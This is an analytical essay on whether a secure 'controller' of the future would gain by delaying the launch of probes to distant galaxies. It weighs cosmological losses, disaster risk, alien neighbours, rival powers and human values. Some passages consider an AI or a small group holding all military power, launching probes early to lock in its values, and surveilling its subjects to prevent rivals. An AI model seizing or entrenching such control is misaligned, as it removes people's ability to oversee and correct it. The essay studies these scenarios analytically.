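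Physicists usually set that threshold at five sigma, where sigma measures how far a result lies from what chance would predict. A deviation of three sigma or more would occur by chance about once in 370 times. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added a more precise measurement of the distant universe. The data favored changing dark energy at 2.7 sigma when DESI was combined with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and at 3.2 sigma when supernovae (exploding stars) were also included. The new measurement reduced the disagreement between DESI and the microwave background under the standard model from 2.4 to 2.2 sigma.

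The result depends heavily on which supernovae astronomers use. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), an analysis of South Pole Telescope data, notes that two of the three main supernova samples now favor evolving dark energy at less than three sigma. In September, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) reported on a new catalogue whose makers saw it as further evidence of change. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, don't quite fit the standard model either.

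*A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (Efstathiou 2026) is the most sceptical of the recent analyses. Combining DESI data with the larger of two new supernova collections gave only a 1.6 sigma preference for changing dark energy. The smaller collection gave 2.0 sigma, but that fell to 0.25 sigma when Efstathiou left out its nearest supernovae, which came mostly from a different survey. An error of about 1 per cent in matching the brightness of near and distant supernovae could create a false signal. Efstathiou sees no compelling case yet for abandoning the standard model.

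If dark energy is weakening, a delay would probably lose less than the standard model predicts, because galaxies will recede more slowly, making R larger and λ smaller. How much smaller is guesswork. Astronomers describe the possible change with a simple formula fitted to past observations, and Efstathiou points out that its parameters may not correspond to anything physical. The formula therefore gives little guidance about the next hundred billion years.

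The worry is that dark energy could fade in a way that eventually makes the universe collapse. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes this "Big Crunch" as a remote possibility, though there are hints of it in some of the new data. It would give every civilisation a deadline, but probably a distant one. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, June 2026) reports on a study which found that the expansion was still speeding up. The expansion would have to stop accelerating and then slow to a halt before the universe could start to collapse.

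The formula for λ also shows how soon travel between galaxies would have to become impossible for a delay to matter. λ would be ten times Ord's figure only if R were about 1.65 billion light years, which would mean that such travel became impossible within roughly two billion years. A 500-year delay would lose 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies only if travel between them became impossible within about 150,000 years. None of the dark-energy results suggests anything so abrupt.

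A controller could also wait for astronomers to learn how space will expand, which would help it choose routes and speeds for its probes. Over a century of waiting, about two in every hundred million reachable galaxies would move out of reach.

### When the loss stops being small

Ord suggests that a delay of tens of millions of years may not matter much in proportion, but a delay of around a billion years would lose a significant part of the universe. On the standard model, the share of galaxies lost reaches 0.1 per cent after about 5.5 million years, 1 per cent after 55 million, 10 per cent after 580 million and 50 per cent after about four billion.

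A delay as long as all of recorded history, about 5,000 years, would lose one part in a million. A delay as long as our species has existed, about 300,000 years, would lose one part in 18,000. Ord rounds the number of galaxies from 17.5 billion to 20 billion, which changes the number more than waiting 500 million years would.

The loss a controller can accept depends on how much it gains by waiting. If reflection would improve the result by only one part in a million, the lost galaxies would cancel the gain after about 5,500 years, or after 1,000 years at Christiano's higher rate of a billionth a year. Even at the higher rate, waiting 500 years would leave a net gain.

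## What else can be lost while a controller waits

A controller can accept Ord's figure for the lost galaxies and still have a strong reason to hurry. Suppose each year of waiting adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that a disaster destroys civilisation before any probe has left. Civilisation's chance of surviving a 500-year wait is e^(−0.05), or about 95 per cent. The controller therefore loses about 5 per cent of the expected value, which is about 500,000 times as much as it loses from galaxies moving out of reach.

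In the rule for deciding when to wait, this extra yearly risk is the hazard rate, h.

| Added risk each year | Expected loss over 500 years | Compared with the lost galaxies | Gain that would repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 4 million times | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 500,000 times | 5.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 50,000 times | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 5,000 times | 0.05% |
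| 1 in 5 billion | 1 part in 10 million | the same | 1 part in 10 million |

In an earlier example, 500 years of reflection improved the result by 1.4 per cent. An added risk of one in 36,000 a year would cancel that gain. No controller could measure its own risks that precisely, so it could never be sure that h was small enough to ignore.

### Risks that an early launch would remove

Many dangers would threaten a controller whether or not it launched, so h includes only the risks that an earlier launch would have removed. The clearest case is a disaster confined to one solar system, such as a war or a plague, which settlements around other stars would survive. If the home civilisation has a one in 1,000 chance of destruction each year, and distant settlements would survive in a tenth of those cases, h is one in 10,000. Settlements would give little protection against a hostile AI that could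 send its own probes after them.

Settlements around other stars would also take time to become useful. The nearest star is more than four light years away, and Sandberg cites an estimate of about 40 years for settlers to start using a new system's resources. An immediate launch would therefore give almost no protection during the first 45 years. Suppose the yearly risk starts at one in 1,000 and halves every decade as the controller becomes more secure. The total risk over all time is about 1.4 per cent, but only 0.06 per cent comes after year 45. That is still about 6,000 times the loss from receding galaxies, but a modest gain from reflection would make up for it.

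In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. At that rate, humanity would have only a 40 per cent chance of avoiding one for 500 years. But he attributed most of the risk to AI and engineered pandemics. A controller has already survived the arrival of advanced AI, and it can police laboratories. Ord put the total natural risk, including asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, at about one in 10,000 a century, or one in a million a year.

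Secure control could reduce even that risk. A controller has no rival power to fight, and it could keep people, factories and copies of its AI on the Moon, among the asteroids and in the outer solar system. A few outposts around nearby stars would add most of the remaining protection while the controller delayed expansion to distant galaxies.

But central control is also dangerous, because one bad decision can affect everybody, with no independent society left to recover from it. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's criticisms, one participant also worried that if most of the remaining dangers are local, staying in one place to think about them could make them worse.

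### If someone overthrows the controller

An overthrow leaves the galaxies intact but lets somebody else decide how to use them. A ruler who wants personal glory loses everything, but an impartial maximizer's loss depends on what the successor would do. If the successor would achieve 90 per cent as much value, the maximizer loses only 10 per cent, so a yearly overthrow risk of one in 1,000 adds one in 10,000 to h. If the successor would do better, the possibility of an overthrow is a reason to wait. Few rulers would expect their opponents to do better, but a maximizer that doubts its own values has to allow for it.

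A change of ruler may not last. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how our influence on the distant future fades as later events push the world into other states. A tyrant who seizes power in the second century of a wait may be gone by the fourth, and the damage may not be permanent unless the tyrant has launched a fleet. But the technology that makes a controller secure could also make a usurper secure.

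Fear of being overthrown could push some controllers to launch early. A ruler devoted to a creed could send out probes that would serve that creed forever, and no later government could call back the fastest ones. This would stop a successor from replacing the ruler's values, but it would also stop the ruler from correcting them with anything they might have learned by waiting. An impartial maximizer should accept that tradeoff only if it expects its successors to do worse than its own unexamined plan.

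Even extinction might not be a total loss, because another civilisation could eventually settle the galaxies that humanity left empty. But if a controller waited, such a civilisation could also settle them before humanity did.

### Alien neighbours

Ord thinks humanity is probably alone in the affectable universe. For the case in which it isn't, he has suggested a rough formula, while warning that he worked it out off the cuff and might have overlooked something. Suppose civilisations arise D light years apart on average, expand at a fraction f of light speed, and keep whatever they reach first. A year's delay then loses about this share of the resources a civilisation could have had:

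3f / D

Suppose two neighbours set out at the same time and meet halfway, D/2 from each home. If one leaves a year late, the other travels f light years in that year, which moves the meeting point f/2 light years towards the latecomer. The latecomer's radius shrinks by a fraction f/D, and its volume by three times that.

With D at a billion light years and f close to 1, the yearly loss is about one part in 300 million. That is around 15 times the loss from the expansion of space, but over 500 years it adds up to only 1.5 parts in a million. A controller would lose one part in a million each year only if its neighbours were about three million light years away, slightly farther than Andromeda. The formula is unreliable at such short distances, because the loss depends on where individual galaxies are.

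Neighbours that close would probably be here already. At nearly the speed of light they would need only three million years to reach us, so they could still be on their way only if they had left within the last three million years, a small part of a history that spans billions of years.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how rare expanding civilisations must be for much of the universe to remain empty. He assumes that each galaxy has had the same constant chance of producing one since 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Civilisations spreading at a tenth of light speed would have filled half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had produced one. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. At the density of galaxies he uses, the civilisations' home galaxies would be about 1.5 billion light years apart in the slow case and 15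 billion in the fast one. Ord's formula gives a yearly loss of about one part in five billion in both cases, the same as the loss from the expansion of space.

The two cases agree because the loss depends on how long a civilisation takes to cross the gap, which is about 15 billion years in each. But neighbours may have set out long before us and already crossed much of it. The time left before the two frontiers meet then gives a better estimate of the loss. If that time is M years, a one-year delay loses roughly 3/(2M) of what the controller could have claimed.

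*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that time. In its model, a civilisation is "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another one displaces it. The model assumes that life has to pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are n such steps, the chance of passing them all rises with the nth power of the time available. Most civilisations should then appear much later than ours, on planets around long-lived stars. Grabby aliens would explain why we are so early, because no new civilisation could evolve after they had filled the universe.

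The model also explains why astronomers see no such aliens. If they expand at more than half the speed of light, they arrive soon after becoming visible, so they would probably already have reached any civilisation in a position to see them. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density they assume, neighbouring civilisations would be roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart.

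They expect our descendants to meet aliens in about 200 million to two billion years, if our descendants expand too. A year's delay would lose between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion. At the higher rate, a 500-year delay would lose just under four parts in a million. In one of their scenarios, the unluckiest 1 per cent of civilisations meet a neighbour within about six million years. Those civilisations would lose about one part in 8,000 by waiting 500 years, which is less than they would lose from an added disaster risk of one in a million a year over the same period.

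The same aliens would reduce what a controller could gain to thirty million galaxies, about a thousandth of the number within reach. But the smaller total leads to the same advice, as with Bostrom's two estimates of lives per second.

Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the unlikely-steps model on which the grabby-aliens argument depends. The physicist S. Jay Olson had earlier modelled expanding civilisations without it and reached broadly similar distances. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2015) tried 81 combinations of expansion speed, human arrival time and rate at which life appears. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light years away, and often much farther, to expect to see one civilisation that had taken over its galaxy. This is the distance to a visible civilisation, not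 the average spacing, but even if D were 250 million light years, expansion at half the speed of light would make the yearly loss only one part in 170 million.

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) uses the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which observers like us are more likely to exist. It favours a universe with plenty of life, but not so much that humanity could not have evolved in an empty galaxy. For expansion at half the speed of light, Olson's average estimate of the peak rate is about six new expanding civilisations every billion years in a cube ten billion light years across. Even ten billion years at that rate would leave them around 2.5 billion light years apart.

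Olson's calculation also suggests that other life would probably occupy the galaxies humanity never claimed. If ambitious life expands at half the speed of light, he would expect it to take about 95 per cent of the universe eventually, even if a full search of the sky found none today. He considers the self-indication assumption the weakest part of the argument because it yields such precise conclusions from so little evidence.

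Aliens might also be much harder to see than these models assume. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without giving off the obvious waste heat of a galaxy-sized civilisation. If so, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that no aliens are on the way. A controller could still take some reassurance from the solar system being unclaimed, since quiet neighbours that had been expanding for a long time would probably have reached it.

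An impartial maximizer would also care how aliens used the galaxies they took. If aliens would create half as much value per galaxy as humans would, the maximizer loses only half the value of each galaxy it gives up, but if they would fill their galaxies with suffering, it loses more than the galaxy's full value. Because it can't know which they would do, it has little reason to treat every alien galaxy as wasted.

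### Human rivals

A controller can lose far more from a short delay when the rival is another country, because both start in the same place and industry may grow very fast. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of a state that releases self-copying robotic machinery. If the machinery doubles 12 times in a year, the state ends the year with 4,096 times as much. A rival a year behind could have far too little industry to dislodge the leader's robots, which might already be on the Moon and the asteroids, and Shulman thinks the gap could be permanent.

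Suppose two equal powers could both start now, but one waits. If industry doubles every month, waiting one month reduces that power's share of their combined industry from a half to a third, and waiting a year reduces it to one part in 4,097. By contrast, a controller with no rivals loses about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies by waiting a month.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output only about once a year. At that rate, a power's share would fall to a third after a one-year pause and to one part in 4,097 after a 12-year pause. That would leave some time to think, but far less than 500 years.

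More industry would also make faster probes possible. Sandberg considers two groups that start together, can turn matter entirely into energy, and can see what the other is doing. He finds that the group with more resources can take everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same destinations as its rival and using its extra resources to make them travel faster.

For example, a group that makes half its resources into probes and converts the rest into launch energy can reach 87 per cent of light speed. A rival with twice the resources can make the same mass of probes from a quarter of them, convert the rest into launch energy, and reach 97 per cent. If we ignore the expansion of space, the richer group's probes would arrive about 120 million years earlier at a galaxy a billion light years away. The richer group could therefore spend millions of years thinking after the poorer group's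 probes leave and still reach the galaxy first.

The poorer group could instead send fewer, faster probes to a handful of targets. The richer group can copy this if it notices, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret. The richer group's advantage also disappears once both sides reach the practical speed limit. Sandberg suggests that they might then gamble on probes that will probably fail, hoping that one gets through first.

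His result suggests how rivals might wait together. If one of them broke an agreement and launched probes, the others could pool their resources to send faster ones. Probes that left a year later at 99.9 per cent of light speed would overtake probes travelling at 99 per cent after about 110 light years. The threat works only if the others detect the launch and can still send probes faster than those already launched.

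A controller that waits must also prevent new rivals from emerging under its rule. If it held its own industry constant, a hidden workshop with a millionth of its capacity could catch up by doubling 20 times. That would take less than two years in Shulman's example and 20 years at AI Frontiers' rate. The controller must therefore either keep expanding its industry or watch everyone closely enough to find such workshops.

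A rebel wouldn't need to match the controller. Olson points out that a society stays at home only if everyone agrees to, because a single decision to launch one self-replicating craft is enough to start settling the universe. If a million groups could each build such a craft, and each had a one in a billion chance of launching it in any year, there would be a 39 per cent chance of an unauthorised launch within 500 years.

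### What prolonged restraint would cost

Hanson's case against the long reflection is largely about what it would take to hold a society back for so long. He argues that small choices by many people tend to point the same way, and within a few decades add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To stop this for centuries, a world government would have to intervene far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static society and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the regime might continue forever.

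A permanent halt would lose nearly everything an impartial maximizer hopes for. If a 500-year wait had a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that risk would be about 100,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach during the 500 years. A wait that overran but eventually ended would be much less serious, since an extra million years would put only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach. The danger Hanson identifies therefore depends on whether anyone could end the wait.

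Delaying expansion might also impair the thinking it was meant to allow. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress, in which case waiting might make the result worse.

In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one supporter of the long reflection replied that even an endless one would be better than extinction or uncontrolled competition that destroyed human values. Hanson disagreed, preferring the competitive world he described in his book *The Age of Em*, where computer copies of human brains do most of the work. He doubted that constraints chosen after a long reflection would improve that world. Others in the discussion pointed out that for most of history people lived in societies that hardly changed, so a slower world might suit people better than Hanson supposes.

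Another participant thought a long reflection could allow many changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as they remained reversible in principle. Hanson replied that whether a change counts as reversible depends on how much cost and coordination one allows. With enough of both, people could reverse almost anything except extinction, so a ban on strictly irreversible changes would forbid very little.

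A controller holding back a fleet could let art, medicine, families and cities change freely and forbid only unauthorised self-replicating probes. Hanson allows that a society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while it considered especially important actions. A ban on launches seems to fit that exception, although he may not have meant a period as long as 500 years. The controller also already has central power, so the danger of creating such a power is no longer a reason to hurry.

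Such a ban would be easier to maintain than most. A participant in the same discussion doubted that any government could hold back a cure for ageing, because people want it for themselves, but thought it might be possible to delay expensive technologies with no clear selfish use. Probes bound for distant galaxies fit that description, and most people would lose nothing by waiting for them, but the controller would still have to guard against the few who wanted to go.

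The controller could avoid a permanent halt by making the ban lapse unless renewed, as Forethought recommends for major new laws. This would prevent a small group that liked the static world from preserving it by blocking change. But a small group that wanted to launch might be able to block the renewal, ending the period of reflection long before anyone had worked out what to do with the galaxies.

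## Whether likely controllers would value distant resources

How long a controller waits to launch its probes depends partly on what it wants. An impartial maximizer would usually gain by waiting if the other risks were small enough, but winning lasting power doesn't make a person or a government impartial. To predict that real controllers would wait, we need evidence that they would care how well distant galaxies are used, and that they would change their plans if they realized on reflection that those plans were mistaken. Nobody has ever held such power, so all the evidence is indirect.

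### Would a government with good advice rush?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that research on the welfare of AI systems could mostly wait, because there would be plenty of time before anyone set the goals of the probes. Another user described how this could go wrong if a few people controlled AI systems that held all the military power and obeyed them indefinitely. Those people might dictate the future without considering the welfare of AIs, and many AIs might suffer as a result.

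Stein-Perlman thought it would be "very weird" for the people choosing the values to choose wrongly. They would have to be in a great rush, or make the mistake despite having ample time to consult superintelligent advisers, and both seemed unlikely.

One respondent asked readers to imagine the Trump administration, or a coalition led by the United States, suddenly having to decide what to do with the cosmos. The respondent hoped that they would proceed thoughtfully but "would not bet" on it. The respondent was probably Will Aldred, because the reply links to a collection of Wei Dai's posts that the respondent had put together, and Aldred (2024) compiled such a collection in *Long Reflection Reading List*.

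The respondent pointed out that a long pause for thought seems obvious to effective altruists, who think differently from most people. All recent American presidents have been religious, for example, and a devout leader may feel little need to ask what the universe is for. The respondent expected decision-makers to give such questions a lot of thought by normal standards, but much less than the stakes warrant. This expectation drew partly on the experience of an acquaintance close to national security, who had been testing how open people there were to something like a long reflection.

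Neither side had much evidence. Stein-Perlman called the view an intuition that was hard to explain to others, and the respondent relied on general impressions of politicians and one person's informal enquiries. The respondent also thought that rushing would be the default if several powers were competing, which forecasters considered about 50 per cent likely. That may well be right, but it does not apply here because a controller has no serious rival.

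Without the race, the two predictions differ less than they seem to. A government that spent ten years on the question would be extraordinarily deliberate by political standards, but ten years is far less than the 2,200 that were best in an earlier example. If AI speeds up reflection enough, ten years might still be plenty. The respondent's prediction is worrying mainly if reflection is slow or the government spends those years on the wrong questions.

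The user who described the bad outcome worried that the ruler would ask the wrong questions. Advisers that do only what their users want will help a thoughtful ruler make the right decision if the ruler asks for that help. But a ruler who is sure of the answer may ask only for help carrying it out, and the advisers may never mention what the plan overlooks. Superintelligent advice and unlimited time would then not improve the decision.

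How AI companies design the advisers could therefore matter as much as how clever the advisers are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill contrasted an AI that works out what someone most wants at that moment with one that helps them reflect on their values. He suspects that society would broadly prefer the reflective kind, and he would like AI to nudge people toward reflection without promoting a particular moral theory. But a ruler who disliked such nudges could presumably ask for an adviser that didn't give them.

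The respondent also doubted that superintelligent advisers would be any good at philosophy, even if they surpassed people at nearly everything else. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, arguing that philosophy could progress quickly because it needs no experiments, and that a machine could plausibly imitate whatever lets humans gain philosophical knowledge. Advisers with this ability would help a controller who wanted to know the answer, but would not give an indifferent controller a reason to seek it.

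### Wanting what is best, whatever it turns out to be

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, examines that motive. It considers the view that under good conditions even a global dictator might work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in bringing it about. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay held this view. MacAskill's summary for Forethought, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, adds that some of them held it without believing there were objective moral truths for the dictator to discover.

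MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Suppose Alice fights poverty and believes that this is the best thing she could do. If she would switch on learning that something else was better, she wants to do whatever is best, which philosophers call being motivated by the good *de dicto*. If she would carry on regardless, she is attached to fighting poverty itself, and her motivation is *de re*. She may behave the same way in both cases until she learns something that counts against her cause.

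A controller attached to a fixed cause, like the AI that wants only copies of one structure, has nothing to gain from moral reflection. Someone determined to fill the galaxies with cathedrals could still be as selfless as an impartial maximizer and care as much about every galaxy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that most people today are closer to wanting more of the things they already like, including their own power, than to wanting what is best. People rarely act as though they knew very little about morality or were eager to learn more. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong.

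People who accept that they might change their minds after more reflection may still not want to act on that possibility now. In one of the essay's examples, someone buying their partner a birthday present suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection they would no longer see a reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. A controller might likewise admit that a wiser version of themselves would use the galaxies differently, and still go ahead with their current plans.

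The essay also argues that moral truth, if it exists, might not motivate people who found it. The correct view would probably seem strange, even alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require sacrifices. If belief doesn't automatically motivate them, they may accept the correct view without acting on it.

If there is no moral truth, people are unlikely to end up agreeing. Two people could both become utilitarians who value only pleasure and still disagree about which of countless possible experiences is the most pleasant, or what kind of mind should have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same place in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but can be far apart after 100 miles.

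This disagreement matters a great deal to whether the future goes well, the essay's main subject, but less to whether a controller would wait. A controller need only expect that their own considered view would be better, by their own standards, than their present one, even if other people would reach different conclusions. Someone who thinks morality is a matter of personal preference can still be wrong about what they would prefer after thinking it over. The essay's doubts about motivation therefore weaken the prediction that controllers would wait more than its doubts about agreement do.

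For a controller who cares about scale, even a small chance of acting on what they learned while waiting would justify the delay. With the 1.4 per cent gain from the earlier example, a chance of one in 100,000 would make up for the lost galaxies. This assumes that there are no other hazards and that the controller would make this calculation at all.

### Whether wealth makes people generous

Once a controller's personal wants are met, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they use the rest of their wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends than does today. They don't expect that share to be a majority, partly because some selfish wants and some ideologies can also absorb any amount of resources.

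MacAskill and Moorhouse see weak evidence in current giving that becoming vastly richer would not make people much more generous. Billionaires have a combined wealth of about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, they could spend some $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but they give away about $50 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. Across the population of rich countries, wealthier people don't seem to give a larger share than others and may give a smaller one.

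The comparison with billionaires is weak partly because a billionaire who gives money away has less to spend on companies, political influence or their children, while a controller who left distant galaxies alone for 500 years would give up nothing they could enjoy at home. On the other hand, the 6 per cent includes gifts to any cause the donor likes, so it probably overstates how many rich people want to do whatever is best. The figures are more useful as a warning against assuming that satisfied people turn to moral philosophy than as an estimate of what a controller would do.

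Patience might also spread through saving. People who care about the distant future have a reason to save and invest, while impatient people spend, so over many generations the patient could come to own most of the world's wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this takes time, and that somebody may make the most important decisions before then. The patient owners might also be saving for the wrong things, such as a mistaken ideology or their own pleasure in the distant future.

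### What surveys suggest

Surveys have measured how much people care about later results and larger quantities. The details given here for two well-known surveys are the ones commonly cited and have not been checked against the original papers.

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 200 experts who had published on discounting. They asked about pure time preference, the rate at which welfare counts for less simply because it comes later. This is separate from the more common reason for discounting, which is that people in the future will probably be richer and need extra money less. The most common answer was zero, as an impartial maximizer would say, and the median was 0.5 per cent a year.

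A controller who discounts the future at about 0.5 per cent a year would value a result about 92 per cent less if it came 500 years later. For this controller, the loss from postponement would be about nine million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Reflection would have to make the result about 12 times as valuable to justify a 500-year wait, and a 10 per cent improvement would justify waiting only about 19 years.

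A controller who took advice from both camps would behave differently from one who chose a discount rate between theirs. If the controller gave equal weight to an adviser who recommended zero and one who recommended 0.5 per cent a year, a result 500 years away would have 54 per cent of its immediate value, and an 85 per cent improvement would justify the wait. However long the delay, the result would keep at least half its value, because the adviser who recommended zero would never discount it.

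The experts were thinking about public projects on Earth and how society should value the future. People often recommend more patience to governments than they show in their own lives, and a ruler need not follow expert advice. Still, the survey shows that experts disagree about whether to be neutral about time, so a controller who consulted human experts would not find them unanimously in favor of Neutrality.

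Surveys suggest that people also differ from the impartial maximizer in how little they respond to quantity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that 2,000 birds would be saved, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by only 10 per cent.

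If a controller's concern for galaxies grew as slowly, 20 billion galaxies would matter only about 60 per cent more than one. Such a controller rejects Proportion, so, like others with satiable wants, they would have little reason to hurry or to plan carefully for distant galaxies.

Answers like these may reveal what people want, or only how they respond to numbers they can't picture. Each group saw one number, so nobody had to say that saving 198,000 more birds was worth just $8. People who saw all three might have corrected themselves. Good advisers could show a controller every comparison and point out insensitivity to scale if it is a mistake. If it is a real preference, their advice would help the controller act on it.

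### Who would end up in control

Controllers will not be a random sample of people, so we could not infer what they want even if we knew ordinary people's values perfectly. People with modest wants have little reason to risk everything for control of the universe. Those who try are more likely to want something without limit, such as glory, the victory of a creed or as much happiness as possible. Those who succeed may therefore care more about distant galaxies than the surveys suggest, without being any more willing to reconsider what to do with them.

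Some traits that help people seize power could also make them poor at reflecting. Althaus (2024) names malevolence and ideological fanaticism as two human failings that a long reflection might not correct.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that at least one person in a million would, after reflection, both reach the correct moral view and want to devote most of their resources to it. In a world of eight billion, that would be at least 8,000 people, and they could trade with everyone else for a share of the galaxies. A single ruler chosen at random would almost certainly not be one of them. A ruling group of a hundred probably wouldn't include one either, but it could easily include someone with a weaker interest in morality, who might persuade the others to leave the distant galaxies alone.

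MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value. That is an average over many possible futures, most of which needn't have a single controller, so it doesn't measure the chance that a controller would wait.

If the controller is an AI, surveys and the habits of billionaires are almost no evidence of what it would value. It could have any rate of time preference and any attitude to scale, depending on how its makers trained it and whether the training worked. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a few people at a handful of companies currently decide what character these systems should have. Whether an AI controller would consider how distant galaxies should be used may depend on whether those people thought to make it curious about the question.
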